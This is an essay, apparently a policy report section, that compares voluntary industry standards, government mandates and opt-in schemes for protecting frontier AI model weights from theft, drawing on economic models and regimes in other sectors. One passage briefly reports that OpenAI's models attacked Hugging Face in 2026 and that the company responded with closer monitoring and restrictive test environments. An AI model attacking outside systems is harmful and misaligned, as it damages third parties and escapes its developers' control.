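The engineers who built a training cluster should choose its security controls, because controls have to fit the system they protect and the engineers understand that system better than any regulator. RAND's experts lend this some support, since they disagreed over whether capping outgoing data would be extremely useful or ruinous. When specialists are this divided, a regulator could easily impose an expensive mistake. Mitch and colleagues also expect standards to reflect real operating constraints better when industry helps write them.

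Engineers who know their own systems may know much less about the attackers. Intelligence agencies see state operations that never become public and have experience vetting staff against foreign recruitment. But a government can share what it knows with willing companies, so this advantage alone doesn't justify a mandate. Mitch and colleagues propose such sharing as part of their voluntary option, along with access to government penetration tests and personnel vetting.

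Expertise doesn't guarantee high standards. Mitch and colleagues cite a review which found that the cybersecurity requirements an industry body wrote for the American electric grid didn't fully cover a leading standards organisation's best practices. Developers also know more about their own security than anyone else does, which makes weak security easier to hide. And a law can specify only the result and let engineers choose their methods, as the EU does when it requires "adequate" protection. Developers' expertise is therefore a good reason to avoid a long list of compulsory controls, but a much weaker reason to avoid mandates altogether.

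### Companies can change controls in weeks

Methods of attack change quickly. A company can often change its controls in weeks, while a government may take years to change a rule, so a company's own standards can keep up with threats better. For example, Mitch and colleagues report that the US Department of Homeland Security had gone more than a decade without reviewing or updating the cybersecurity guidance for its programme to secure high-risk chemical plants, and that some plants no longer found the standards relevant.

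OpenAI, by contrast, acted quickly after its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. By mid-August, Kahn reports, it had paused parts of its training for two weeks and was introducing closer monitoring and more restrictive test environments. These measures were meant to contain models and followed an attack, but they show how soon a developer can respond without waiting for a regulator.

The speed of voluntary standards is less of an advantage at the highest security levels on RAND's scale. A security team can withdraw someone's access in minutes, but it can't build hardware limits or a completely isolated network in a few weeks. Old rules do harm when they require obsolete controls or when compliance occupies people who could be doing something more useful, but they don't stop a company from adding new controls.

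Companies in other industries complain of this second problem. In September 2025, GAO, Congress's auditor, convened seven representatives of industry organisations from several critical sectors for its report *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026). They described duplicated requirements, slightly different definitions, and incident reports with different deadlines and thresholds. They also said that agencies' reporting requirements can compete with industry priorities. Frontier developers will soon have a similar complaint, since California, New York and the EU's Code set different deadlines for reporting serious incidents.

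Seven opinions from regulated industries can't show that overlapping rules make anyone less secure. The participants also wanted regulators to harmonise the rules rather than abolish them. In its *Response to WH Executive Order*, the National Artificial Intelligence Association, an industry body, similarly asks Congress for "one clear federal standard" to replace conflicting state laws, though it wants any framework to preserve innovation and work for companies of all sizes.

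A company can loosen voluntary controls as quickly as it tightened them. If a rival is about to release a better model, a manager can drop a slow approval step the same afternoon, and outsiders may never hear of it. Public promises can also change quickly. Anthropic (2026) moved part of its safety policy from hard commitments to "nonbinding but publicly-declared" targets without needing anyone's permission. Mandated rules are slower to change, which keeps bad rules in force but also prevents a company in a hurry from dropping good ones.

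### Staff take more care over rules they chose

Many controls depend on how carefully people carry them out. An employee who has to approve a colleague's request to copy weights can examine the request or approve it without reading it, and an inspector who finds the approval in a log can't tell which happened. If people take more care over rules they chose, the same written standard will protect weights better when it is voluntary.

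Mitch and colleagues cautiously support this idea. They think an industry-run certification scheme could create "a sense of ownership" and perhaps "more meaningful adherence" than a government-led one. But they rate it "medium-low" for both security and likely compliance, because it would have to stay lenient enough to attract members. Research on American hospitals also favours voluntary investment, though it concerns medical records rather than AI.

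A chief executive may voluntarily sign a pledge, but the engineer who has to follow the resulting procedure didn't choose it and may resent it as much as a government rule. Companies that already care about security are also more likely to adopt a demanding standard, and that same concern may be why they apply it well. Adopting the standard wouldn't make a careless company careful, whether it signed up voluntarily or the law required it.

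Regulators can try to get some of this benefit by involving industry in writing the rules. Mitch and colleagues found at least some coordination between government and industry in every regime they reviewed, including the mandatory ones.

### A legal minimum can become the level at which companies stop

Lawmakers usually have to set a minimum that every covered company can reach, so it will be lower than what the best companies could achieve. Once a company meets the minimum, its managers can cite compliance as a reason not to spend more. A mandate could therefore lower security at the companies that would otherwise have done best.

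Whether this makes theft more likely overall depends on how many companies relax. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five developers face yearly chances of theft of 2%, 2%, 4%, 8% and 8%. Together they would have an average of 0.24 thefts a year. A law then requires each developer to keep its chance at or below 5%. If the two weakest developers improve to 5% and the others don't change, the average falls to 0.18. If all five settle at 5%, it rises to 0.25, slightly more than with no law.

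The argument depends on the stronger developers having a reason to relax their security, and this conflicts with the property argument. A developer that kept its risk at 2% to protect its own property still has that property to protect after the law passes, so it should keep its controls. It would be more likely to relax them if it had bought the extra security to impress customers or prevent regulation. A certificate of compliance might then satisfy the customers at lower cost, and the developer could no longer prevent regulation.

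A minimum can also encourage companies to spend more on security. Mitch and colleagues argue that common requirements reduce the competitive disadvantage of security spending, because each company can trust that its peers have to spend too. Companies can stop at a voluntary standard just as they can at a legal one, especially if its drafters keep it easy to meet in order to attract members. The premise that companies stop at the minimum needs evidence from industries that have had one.

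### The forcing function and the race to the top

The five arguments explain why developers might secure their weights without a law, but deadlines and competition can still keep a company from acting on its good intentions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was an attempt to prevent this through "if-then" commitments. If a model exceeded a certain level of capability, such as the ability to help create dangerous weapons, Anthropic was to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse of the model and theft of its weights. In February 2026 the company said it had expected the policy to work partly through "an internal forcing function" and "a race to the top."

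A company's security team normally has to compete with product teams for engineers and money, and its requests are easy to postpone because a theft may never happen. If the company voluntarily makes certain safeguards a condition of training or launching a model, postponing them also postpones the launch, so product managers have a reason to help the security team finish.

A company adopts such a rule voluntarily and requires its staff to follow it, so the rule works only while the company's leaders are willing to delay a launch. They can also revise it when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic reports that its policy led it to develop stronger safeguards, but its example is software that blocks dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons. This is evidence that such a rule can push a company to improve its safeguards, though not that it has made model weights harder to steal.

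Anthropic hoped that publishing its policy would encourage other companies to do the same and start a race to the top, in which rivals compete to have better safeguards. Suppose strong security costs a developer $50 million a year. If it brings in $70 million of extra business from customers who value it, every developer gains by adopting it. If it brings in only $20 million, each developer does better by spending less, and the result is a race to the bottom. Mitch and colleagues worry about the second case, in which developers see security as a costly constraint and doubt that their peers are paying for it.

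Customers can reward developers only for security they can see. They can read a published policy, but they can't inspect the servers, and a developer has good reason to keep some details secret from attackers. Competition between developers may therefore improve the documents more than the protection. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, which is good evidence that policies spread. Even the documents are hard to compare. Mitch and colleagues cite a review of the frameworks from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which found that they drew on at least six different standards and guides.

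Rivals could try to prevent a race to the bottom by agreeing on how much to spend or which controls to install. Mascellino reports that the Accord's signatories promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety, and they could use those meetings to discuss weight security. Sacks, however, accuses companies seeking antitrust relief of wanting to "form a cartel". He was responding to proposals for slowing development, and sharing advice on preventing theft is much easier to defend. But an agreement that punished a company for spending too little would look more like the kind of coordination he opposes.

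Anthropic hoped that voluntary standards would become industry standards or inform later laws, but it foresaw that some safeguards for more capable models would be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve. In 2026 it gave SL5 as an example, citing RAND's judgement that this level would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic's reasoning implies that voluntary standards are most promising for security that a developer can achieve alone and at reasonable cost, and least promising for protection against the most capable states.

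## The case for government mandates

A developer that guards its weights badly puts other people at risk as well as itself. Supporters of mandates think that developers will therefore invest too little in security unless the law requires more. They also argue that a developer that is more careful than its rivals is at a competitive disadvantage, and that customers can't reward good security because they can't see it.

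### The Gordon-Loeb model

In 2002 the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published a simple model of how much a company should spend to protect its information. In 2015 they and two colleagues extended it to include harm suffered by others. The model uses these quantities:

- L is the damage a successful attack would do, multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks.
- v, the vulnerability, is the chance that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing extra on security.
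- z is the extra amount the company spends.
- S(z, v) is the chance that an attack succeeds once the company has spent z.
- a measures how much protection each unit of money buys.

The company wants to minimise z + S(z, v)L, its spending plus its expected loss. Gordon and Loeb used several formulas for S, and a simple version of one is v/(az + 1). Under this formula, the first million dollars reduces the risk far more than the hundredth. The company should stop spending when another million would reduce its expected loss by less than a million. This happens when avL/(az + 1)² = 1, so the best amount to spend is z = (√(avL) − 1)/a.

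An illustrative developer has v = 0.5 and a = 0.1, with money measured in millions of dollars, and is certain to be attacked. If a theft would cost the developer $2,000 million, avL is 100 and its square root is 10. The developer should then spend $90 million, which leaves a 5% chance of theft.

The 2015 extension adds other people's losses to L. If the same theft would cost outsiders 18,000, the total loss is 20,000. The best level of security spending for society is then about 306, which reduces the chance of theft to about 1.6%.

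The developer has no reason to raise its spending from 90 to 306. Doing so would reduce the combined cost to everyone, including the developer, from 1,090 to about 622, but it would raise the developer's own cost from 190 to about 338. A well-informed and competent company would therefore spend 90, so the argument doesn't depend on developers being careless or ignorant.

The model also limits how much spending is justified. In this example the total loss is ten times the private loss, but it justifies only about 3.4 times the spending. Gordon and his colleagues showed that, for the kinds of formula they studied, outside harm should raise spending by no more than about 37% of the expected outside loss.

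A regulator would have to estimate v, a and L, and could get them badly wrong. This example leaves a lot of room for error, because requiring any amount between 90 and 990 would leave society better off than letting the developer spend 90, provided the extra money bought protection at the same rate. But if a theft did no harm to outsiders, every million above 90 would be wasted.

### What the model leaves out

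The basic model treats one company in isolation and takes the chance of an attack as given, but real attackers choose among targets. Farrow and Szanton (2016), in *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance*, extended the model to cover attackers who switch targets and defences that several firms share. If one developer's better security sends a thief to another developer, the public gains less than the calculation above suggests. A rule that covers every developer reduces this problem because it leaves fewer easy targets.

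A single value of a also can't represent every attacker, because money spent against a state-level attacker probably buys much less protection than money spent against a criminal. If a is 0.01 instead of 0.1, the developer in the example would spend 216 and accept a risk of about 16%, while the best amount for society would be 900, with a risk of 5%. The gap between private and social spending would be more than three times as large as when a is 0.1.

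The formula also assumes that every extra dollar improves security a little. That is reasonable for spending on staff who monitor the logs, but a completely isolated network that is only half built may add very little security. The model leaves out time, though a developer may care more about a two-month delay than about $50 million.

An externality (a cost that falls on outsiders) also does not by itself show that a mandate is the best remedy. The government could pay for the extra 216, or courts could make developers pay for outside harm. Farrow and Szanton examined legal cases to estimate how far courts already do this for security failures in general. Harm from stolen weights is difficult to trace, so lawsuits are a weak remedy for it, which strengthens the case for a subsidy or a mandate.

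### A developer that spends alone falls behind

Suppose two developers are equally advanced, and each could spend two months improving its security before training its next model. If both do, they stay level. If only one does, it falls two months behind. Each might be willing to wait if it knew the other would, but might start training at once because it doesn't know. A mandate would solve this problem, and so might a pledge if each developer could check that the other was keeping it. But if each would rather race ahead even when its rival waits, a pledge won't hold, and only a rule with penalties will get them both to wait.

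Mitch and colleagues cite former employees of leading AI companies who said the companies were lax about safety and security because they did not want to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) also warned of a race to the bottom spurred by commercial incentives.

Amodei's own company, Anthropic, postponed training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, partly to have more time to improve the security of its weights. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes Amodei as saying that no security incident prompted the delay. No law required it, so competition doesn't always prevent a developer from waiting. But Anthropic was ahead at the time, according to the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, and a company in the lead can wait two months more easily than one that is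 trying to catch up.

Amodei also describes how competition can help. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then take much more interest in those practices. This could spread visible security policies, but it would do less for controls that recruits can't see before they join.

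Even if most developers behave well, one careless company can undo much of the benefit. Suppose four developers each have a 2% yearly chance of having their model weights stolen and a fifth has a 20% chance. The chance of at least one theft is about 26%. If the four careful companies halve their risk, the overall chance falls only to 23%. If the careless one reduces its risk to 5% instead, the overall chance falls to 12%. Stanton reports that Amodei makes the same point about AI safety in general, warning that the "defection of one company" would be enough to endanger the public. A voluntary standard tends to attract the companies that need it least. However, the calculation assumes that all five models would be equally dangerous if stolen, and a thief would gain much less from a weak model than from a leading one.

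### Outsiders cannot see good security

Suppose a customer would pay a developer an extra $10 million a year for excellent security but can't tell which developers have it. If the customer believes that half of them do, it might pay any of them an extra $5 million. A careless developer then earns the same premium as a careful one without spending as much on security. The careful developer has a reason to spend less too, and as customers come to expect this, the premium shrinks. The economist George Akerlof described this process in 1970, using the market for used cars.

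Customers can't judge an AI developer's security the way car buyers eventually learn which cars break down. They may never learn that a developer's model weights were stolen, since the developer may not know either, and even a careful developer can't safely publish everything about its defences.

A regulator can examine a company's servers, talk to its staff and order a penetration test, then publish only whether the company passed, so that details the public shouldn't see stay private. Mitch and colleagues found that even well-intentioned organisations may fall short of their obligations without independent checks. In health care and defence contracting, for example, audits found basic safeguards missing at organisations that had been assessing themselves.

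A developer that hires an auditor voluntarily chooses the auditor and decides what the auditor can see. The government could instead license auditors and set the standard they apply. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, defends this arrangement for catastrophic risks, which it calls "too consequential to leave optional". It favours private verifiers over a government laboratory because the necessary tests don't exist yet. The lack of tests is a serious problem for judging whether a model is dangerous, but a smaller one for securing model weights, because penetration testing is already an established trade. Even so, no test can reproduce an attack by a major intelligence service.

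### RAND's comparison of four approaches

Mitch and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison of mandates with the alternatives. They studied American security regimes for chemical plants, the electric grid, nuclear power, classified contracts, defence contractors, government cloud services, health records and payment cards. (They refer to seven cases in the text but list these eight in the overview.) They chose regimes that differed in who ran them, what they protected and whether firms had to take part.

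They also interviewed 17 people from the federal government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025. Few of them worked at AI companies at the time, and some federal experts were reluctant to talk during the change of administration.

From the cases they drew four elements of a working regime:

- **Leadership and capacity:** a body with the legal authority, money and expertise to run the regime.
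- **Requirements:** clear standards, which can name the controls to install, name the result to achieve, or vary with the risk.
- **Verification:** audits, incident reports, scans or other checks on whether firms comply.
- **Enforcement:** fines, the loss of a licence or contract, or public exposure.

A mandate with strong requirements can still fail if the regulator has too few inspectors. The researchers found that regimes with a weak or missing element had more trouble getting firms to comply. They also recommend matching the burden to each firm's risk and resources, and consulting affected firms.

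They then rated four approaches to frontier AI. Under the two in the middle rows of the table, only developers that choose to take part have to meet the standard.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Sparing industry a burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | Low |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry-led certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
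| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | High |

These ratings are judgements, since the researchers had too little data on actual security to say which approach protects best. The "high" ratings follow mostly from a mandate's design, which covers every high-risk developer and lets a regulator punish violations. They therefore apply to a mandate that works as intended, but several of the mandatory regimes in the case studies had outdated guidance or too few staff.

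The mandate they rated is hypothetical and far more demanding than any American law now in force. Congress would turn the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation into a regulator, with a five-member board to oversee major decisions. Developers would fall into three tiers based on the computing power they used in training. Those that used more than 10^26 operations would have to write a plan for defending against attacks by nation-states, and would face regular audits and government penetration tests.

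The basic controls might correspond to SL3 on RAND's scale, and the stricter standards would generally aim for SL3 and SL4. Although "high" security is the highest of the four options, it wouldn't aim for SL5, the level of protection that people worried about the most capable states would want.

Developers would report serious incidents within 72 hours and send the regulator a risk report every quarter. A company that failed an audit would first get a plan for correcting the problems, with perhaps 30 days for critical failures and 90 for moderate ones. If it didn't comply, fines for the worst violations would start at $10 million, plus daily penalties of perhaps $5 million. The researchers suggest capping the total at a share of revenue, such as 2%. The regulator could also stop the company from training new models until it fixed the problem, a threat that would probably matter more than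 the fine to a developer racing its competitors.

### What Anthropic has proposed

Anthropic used to campaign mainly for laws requiring developers to disclose their practices. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which introduced two sets of legislative proposals in June 2026, concluded that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient". The more detailed *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

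These developers would have to maintain a security programme that covers their model weights, the computers that train and run models, their internal processes and the access they give to partners. The programme would need to protect against threats from outsiders and insiders, and be "scaled to the consequences of compromise". They would describe it publicly in general terms and give a government agency the details on request.

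Regular penetration tests would cover the weights, secret training methods and insider threats. The developer would tell the agency what kinds of weaknesses the testers found and whether it had fixed them. Outside evaluators with special access to a model would need security appropriate to that access. Developers would also have 15 days to report any theft of weights, including thefts that hurt nobody, which California's law doesn't require them to report.

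The framework is weaker on enforcement. Developers could face civil penalties for failing to run evaluations, publish a safety framework or report incidents, or for falsely certifying that they had followed their own safety framework, but not for poor security. The options for blocking a model depend mainly on missing or inadequate evaluations and on the danger of models "as deployed", so a developer with careful evaluations and poorly secured servers might escape punishment. The framework also doesn't specify a security level. To make it a strong mandate for protecting model weights, Congress would have to add a minimum level and a penalty for missing it.

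A later draft bill from Anthropic would let the government block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Politico obtained the confidential text in October, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

In late November Amodei set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, compulsory testing, evaluators based inside the companies, a limit on using AI to improve AI, and control over the industry's pace. He discusses weight security separately from these principles, along with export controls on chips and a ban on remote access to data centres, when he explains how to slow down without letting China catch up.

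Two of the principles could still improve weight security. Evaluators with "roughly employee-like access" to a company's risk controls could notice that staff were ignoring a rule about copying weights. The government could also block the training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, and lawmakers could define unacceptable risk to include a serious risk of theft. But each evaluator would be another person a spy could recruit, so evaluators would need vetting and limits on what they could copy.

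### The objections

Whether a mandate is worth its cost depends on how much harm a theft would do to outsiders. In the Gordon-Loeb example, requiring the higher spending costs the developer about $148 million a year and saves society as a whole about $468 million, but only because outsiders stand to lose $18 billion. If that figure is far too high, a cheaper rule or none would be better. Mitch and colleagues warn that strict standards could slow even rich developers and help competitors in China. Supporters of mandates can answer that a stolen model would help those competitors too.

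A stronger objection is that legislation is slow, and Amodei partly agrees. "Policy—and especially legislation—moves very slowly," he wrote in June, in an essay that Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) summarises. A mandate offers no protection until it passes, and Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation. But once a law exists, an agency can update the details without returning to Congress. Anthropic proposes that the agency review at least once a year which developers the law should cover. There are also few frontier developers, so Mitch and colleagues think a regulator could deal with each one more directly than in industries with thousands of firms.

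Small firms might find the rules hardest to meet. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to handle a complex certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers don't. Anthropic's thresholds would exempt most such firms. But they would also exempt a company with $400 million in AI revenue and $900 million in research spending, however capable its model, and a thief might find that company the easiest target. RAND's hypothetical mandate would instead require even developers in its lowest tier to meet the basic controls, which could be expensive for a small company whose model few people would want to steal.

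In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" and blamed it for a wave of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Fortune (2026) reported Amodei's later reply that the effect of regulation "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of", and that Anthropic tries to propose rules that disadvantage frontier companies. Few people outside the company seem persuaded. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a "chilly reception" for Amodei's November proposals.

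Karpf accepts that regulation can improve companies' incentives but objects to letting the company leading the AI race write the rules. Congress could address this objection by taking advice from independent security experts and smaller developers.

Anthropic's exemptions address Sacks's complaint about start-ups better than they would address one from a medium-sized rival. If a security programme costs $90 million a year, it would take 15% of the revenue of a developer that earns $600 million but less than 0.2% for one that earns $50 billion, and both would be above the threshold. A rule could therefore spare start-ups and still strengthen the largest companies against medium-sized competitors.

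## The case for standards that bind those who opt in

Supporters of opt-in standards argue that a security promise protects model weights only if someone can check it and punish the company for breaking it. A law can provide for both, but so can a contract or an insurance policy, which doesn't have to cover every developer.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government contract earns a developer $100 million a year before security costs and requires security that costs $40 million. The developer gains by accepting, but once it holds the contract, it could save the $40 million by neglecting the security. If auditors would catch this in only one year out of five, the penalty has to exceed $200 million to make cheating unprofitable, so losing one year's contract wouldn't be enough. An opt-in standard therefore needs a benefit large enough to attract developers, as well as checks and penalties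 strong enough to make them comply. Existing schemes have often had either the benefit or the enforcement, but not both.

### Government purchasing

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) has set security requirements for cloud services sold to US federal agencies since 2011. A provider writes a security plan, an accredited assessor tests the service, and the government decides whether to authorise it. Other agencies can then reuse that work. The provider has to keep scanning its systems and fixing the vulnerabilities it finds. If it doesn't, it can lose its authorisation and its federal customers.

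FedRAMP couldn't process applications fast enough, and Mitch and colleagues report that some agencies responded by using uncertified services. GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (2019) found that 15 of 24 large agencies were using services without FedRAMP authorisation, and that one agency was using 90 of them. A provider has less reason to pay for an assessment if agencies will buy from it anyway. The programme has since become faster. In July 2025 the agency that runs it announced 114 authorisations so far that fiscal year, more than double the previous year's total.

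Authorisation also doesn't guarantee protection from a state-level attacker. In 2023 hackers linked to China read the email of senior US officials through Microsoft's cloud service, which had FedRAMP authorisation. The government's Cyber Safety Review Board later called the intrusion preventable.

FedRAMP also leaves a gap in protecting model weights. Several developers sell models to agencies through cloud services that are already authorised. Mitch and colleagues point out that this lets a developer serve the government without applying the full set of controls to its own development environment. A thief could therefore steal a model from the developer's research cluster even if the agency's copy is in a well-guarded data centre.

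Section 1513 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 could close this gap for Pentagon suppliers. It requires the Pentagon to write a framework of cyber and physical security standards for the AI it acquires, and to make contractors follow it (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). The rules would apply to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts such a system under an agreement with the department. They would cover the components involved in developing and deploying a model, including weights, source code and training data.

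The framework must give priority to the most capable systems. Its strictest tier must offer protection similar to that of national security systems, the government's own computers for intelligence and military work. But the Pentagon must weigh the security benefits against the downside of slowing AI development. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, suspect that speed will win, because the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, used almost those words in a January memo.

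Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that Congress set no deadline for the framework. Congress required only a status update to its defence committees by 16 June 2026. The Pentagon appears to have published neither the framework nor the update by early December, though it may have sent the update privately.

Meanwhile the department has suspended part of the programme it was supposed to build on. Section 1513 calls for extending existing schemes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks defence contractors' security. On 13 July the Pentagon halted CMMC's move to compulsory outside assessments, according to McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026), and the Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) confirms that only the self-assessments remain. In September officials were still reviewing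 industry's comments on reform, according to Harper's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (2026).

One reason for the suspension was a shortage of assessors, which shouldn't be a problem for an AI scheme. About 100 authorised assessment firms were supposed to audit more than 100,000 contractors, according to SecureWorld's *The CMMC Phase II Suspension*. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so they would be much easier to cover if the Pentagon found people with the right skills. The same defence act may help with the technical content. A separate section directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting AI from theft by nation-states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

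The Pentagon may have trouble finding the staff. In February 2026 its office for the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Securing weights is a different job from that office's, but both require people who understand AI and will work for a government salary.

Two senators, Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand, want to use the Pentagon's purchasing power more directly. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes their bill, which covers companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. These companies would have to tell the Pentagon who has access to their weights, confirm at least every 90 days that this information is still accurate, and report a theft within 72 hours. The bill would improve the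 Pentagon's knowledge of weight security but would not set a minimum standard, because its security guidance is voluntary.

Purchasing rules reach only companies that sell to the government. In May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google and five other companies to use their AI on classified networks. It left out Anthropic, because the two were in a dispute over how the military could use Anthropic's models. A security standard attached to those agreements would therefore have missed a leading developer for a reason unrelated to the security of its weights.

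### The payment card standard

In 2004 Visa, Mastercard and three other card networks combined their security rules into one standard, PCI DSS, for every business that handles card data. The networks founded a council in 2006 that maintains the standard. It has 12 main requirements and is fairly prescriptive, but a business may use a different control if it can show that it achieves the same objective.

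The council writes the rules and approves assessors, and the card networks punish violations through a chain of contracts. A network can fine the bank that processes a merchant's card payments, and the bank can pass the fine on to the merchant or stop processing its payments. The biggest merchants need a detailed assessment every year, while most small ones fill in a self-assessment questionnaire. Many businesses also need a council-approved company to scan their internet-facing systems every three months.

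A shop may refuse the card networks' terms, but then it can't take cards. Few shops can afford that, so the networks have little trouble attracting participants.

They have had less success in keeping those participants compliant. Verizon, which sells PCI assessments, tracks the share of organisations that still meet every requirement when an assessor checks them between annual validations. Its *Payment Security Report* put the figure at 11% in 2012, 55% in 2016, 28% in 2019 and 43% in 2020. These organisations aren't a random sample, and a company fails if it misses a single requirement, so many of the failures may have been minor. Still, the threat of fines didn't prevent the share from halving between 2016 and 2019.

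The case of Heartland Payment Systems, an American card processor, shows that the checks are weak and the penalties strong. Heartland passed its assessment in April 2008, when its corporate network had already been entered by attackers who later stole the details of more than 100 million cards. Visa then removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies, and Heartland agreed to pay up to $60 million to banks that had issued Visa cards. Such a large penalty gives other processors a reason to take care, but it depends on someone discovering the theft. Banks notice stolen card numbers when criminals use them, whereas stolen model weights produce no such signal.

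Rahaman, Wang and Yao tested the scanners used to certify compliance with the payment card industry (PCI) standard in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2020). They built an imitation online shop, BuggyCart, in which they could switch on 35 security flaws relevant to the standard, and ran six PCI scanners against it. None of the six fully followed the PCI council's scanning guidelines, and scanners would certify a shop that still had major flaws. The researchers then ran a simple scanner of their own on 1,203 real shopping websites and found at least one violation that should have led to a failed scan on 86% of them.

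A likely cause is that merchants choose and pay the companies that scan them. A strict scanning company creates work for its customers, who can switch to a more lenient one. A scheme for frontier developers could reduce this problem by having an independent body assign auditors, or by testing them as the BuggyCart researchers did. For example, the body could ask a developer's security chief to hide a dummy weight file on a poorly guarded server and see whether the auditors found it.

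### The nuclear operators' institute

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of that year, the companies that ran American nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to improve one another's safety, and all of them joined. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) explains that they cooperated because each company believed another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against nuclear power and close the whole industry, however well the company ran its own plants.

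INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. The team, which includes experienced staff from other companies, spends about two weeks watching people work as well as reading documents, then grades the plant. INPO keeps the grades from the public, but the industry's chief executives meet every year and learn how their plants compare. An executive with a poor grade has to face peers who understand what it means and whose own businesses his plant endangers.

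Plant operators have a financial reason to seek good grades, as well as a wish to avoid embarrassment. The industry's mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the grades when it sets premiums. Because the insurer pays for accidents, it has a good reason to want honest grades, unlike a scanning company that a merchant can replace.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a plant, backs up the institute. Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggests that criticism from peers had much more effect once a regulator's order was costing the plant money. INPO criticised the plant's management for years without getting enough improvement. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. With the plant losing money every day, INPO told the owner's board that its management was failing,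 and the company's top executives left.

Safety improved in these years. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor per year in 1980 to fewer than two in the early 1990s. It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island.

INPO's record is evidence about safety more than security. Equipment failures aren't planned, but a thief may study the inspection schedule and choose a plant whose inspectors have just left. Safety engineers can also learn from many small failures, such as unplanned shutdowns, which everyone at the plant notices. The industry rehearses armed attacks on its plants, but the NRC, not INPO, oversees the official tests.

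Most nuclear companies were also regional monopolies that didn't compete for customers, so an engineer from one could inspect another's plant without much commercial risk. But an OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Google's training cluster might learn things worth billions of dollars. Frontier developers could use a neutral staff instead, but they would lose some of the peer pressure and current expertise that made INPO's visits effective.

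### Liability for false security claims

A developer can also bind itself by describing its security measures, because a false description can count as deception even where no law required those measures.

The FTC has brought such cases against technology companies for years. In 2020 it accused Zoom, the video-calling company, of claiming stronger encryption than it provided. Zoom settled without admitting the charge, under a 20-year order requiring it to run a security programme and have it independently assessed every other year. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can seek large penalties if the company breaks a settlement order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating an earlier privacy order. A company that makes a false claim about its voluntary security measures can therefore become legally bound to maintain security and submit to outside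 checks.

The FTC would have to show that a false claim about weight security was likely to affect consumers' decisions. Someone who uses a chatbot to write letters may care whether a thief could read them, but not whether a thief could copy the model. A business customer or an investor is more likely to care about the model being copied.

A public statement about security can support a fraud case under securities law, which protects investors. After the SolarWinds attack, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the company and its security chief in 2023, alleging among other things that the company's website had misdescribed its password and access controls. In 2024 a judge dismissed most of the case but let the website claim proceed. The SEC dropped the suit in November 2025, before any trial, so the threat of such a case also depends on whether the agency chooses to pursue it.

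Government contractors face a stronger version of the same liability. Under the False Claims Act, a company that obtains federal money by lying about its compliance can owe three times the government's loss. MORSECORP, a defence contractor, gave the Pentagon a self-assessed security score of 104 out of a maximum of 110. A consultant later put the true score at −142, and the company took almost a year to correct the score it had reported. It paid $4.6 million to settle in 2025. Morgan Lewis' *GovCon Update* (2026) describes another cybersecurity settlement as a sign that the Justice Department still prioritises such cases.

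The act also lets an employee who reports the fraud sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money, often 15% to 25%. Outsiders can't see a developer's servers, but if the developer promised security controls in a federal contract, an engineer who knows that half of them are missing has a financial reason to say so.

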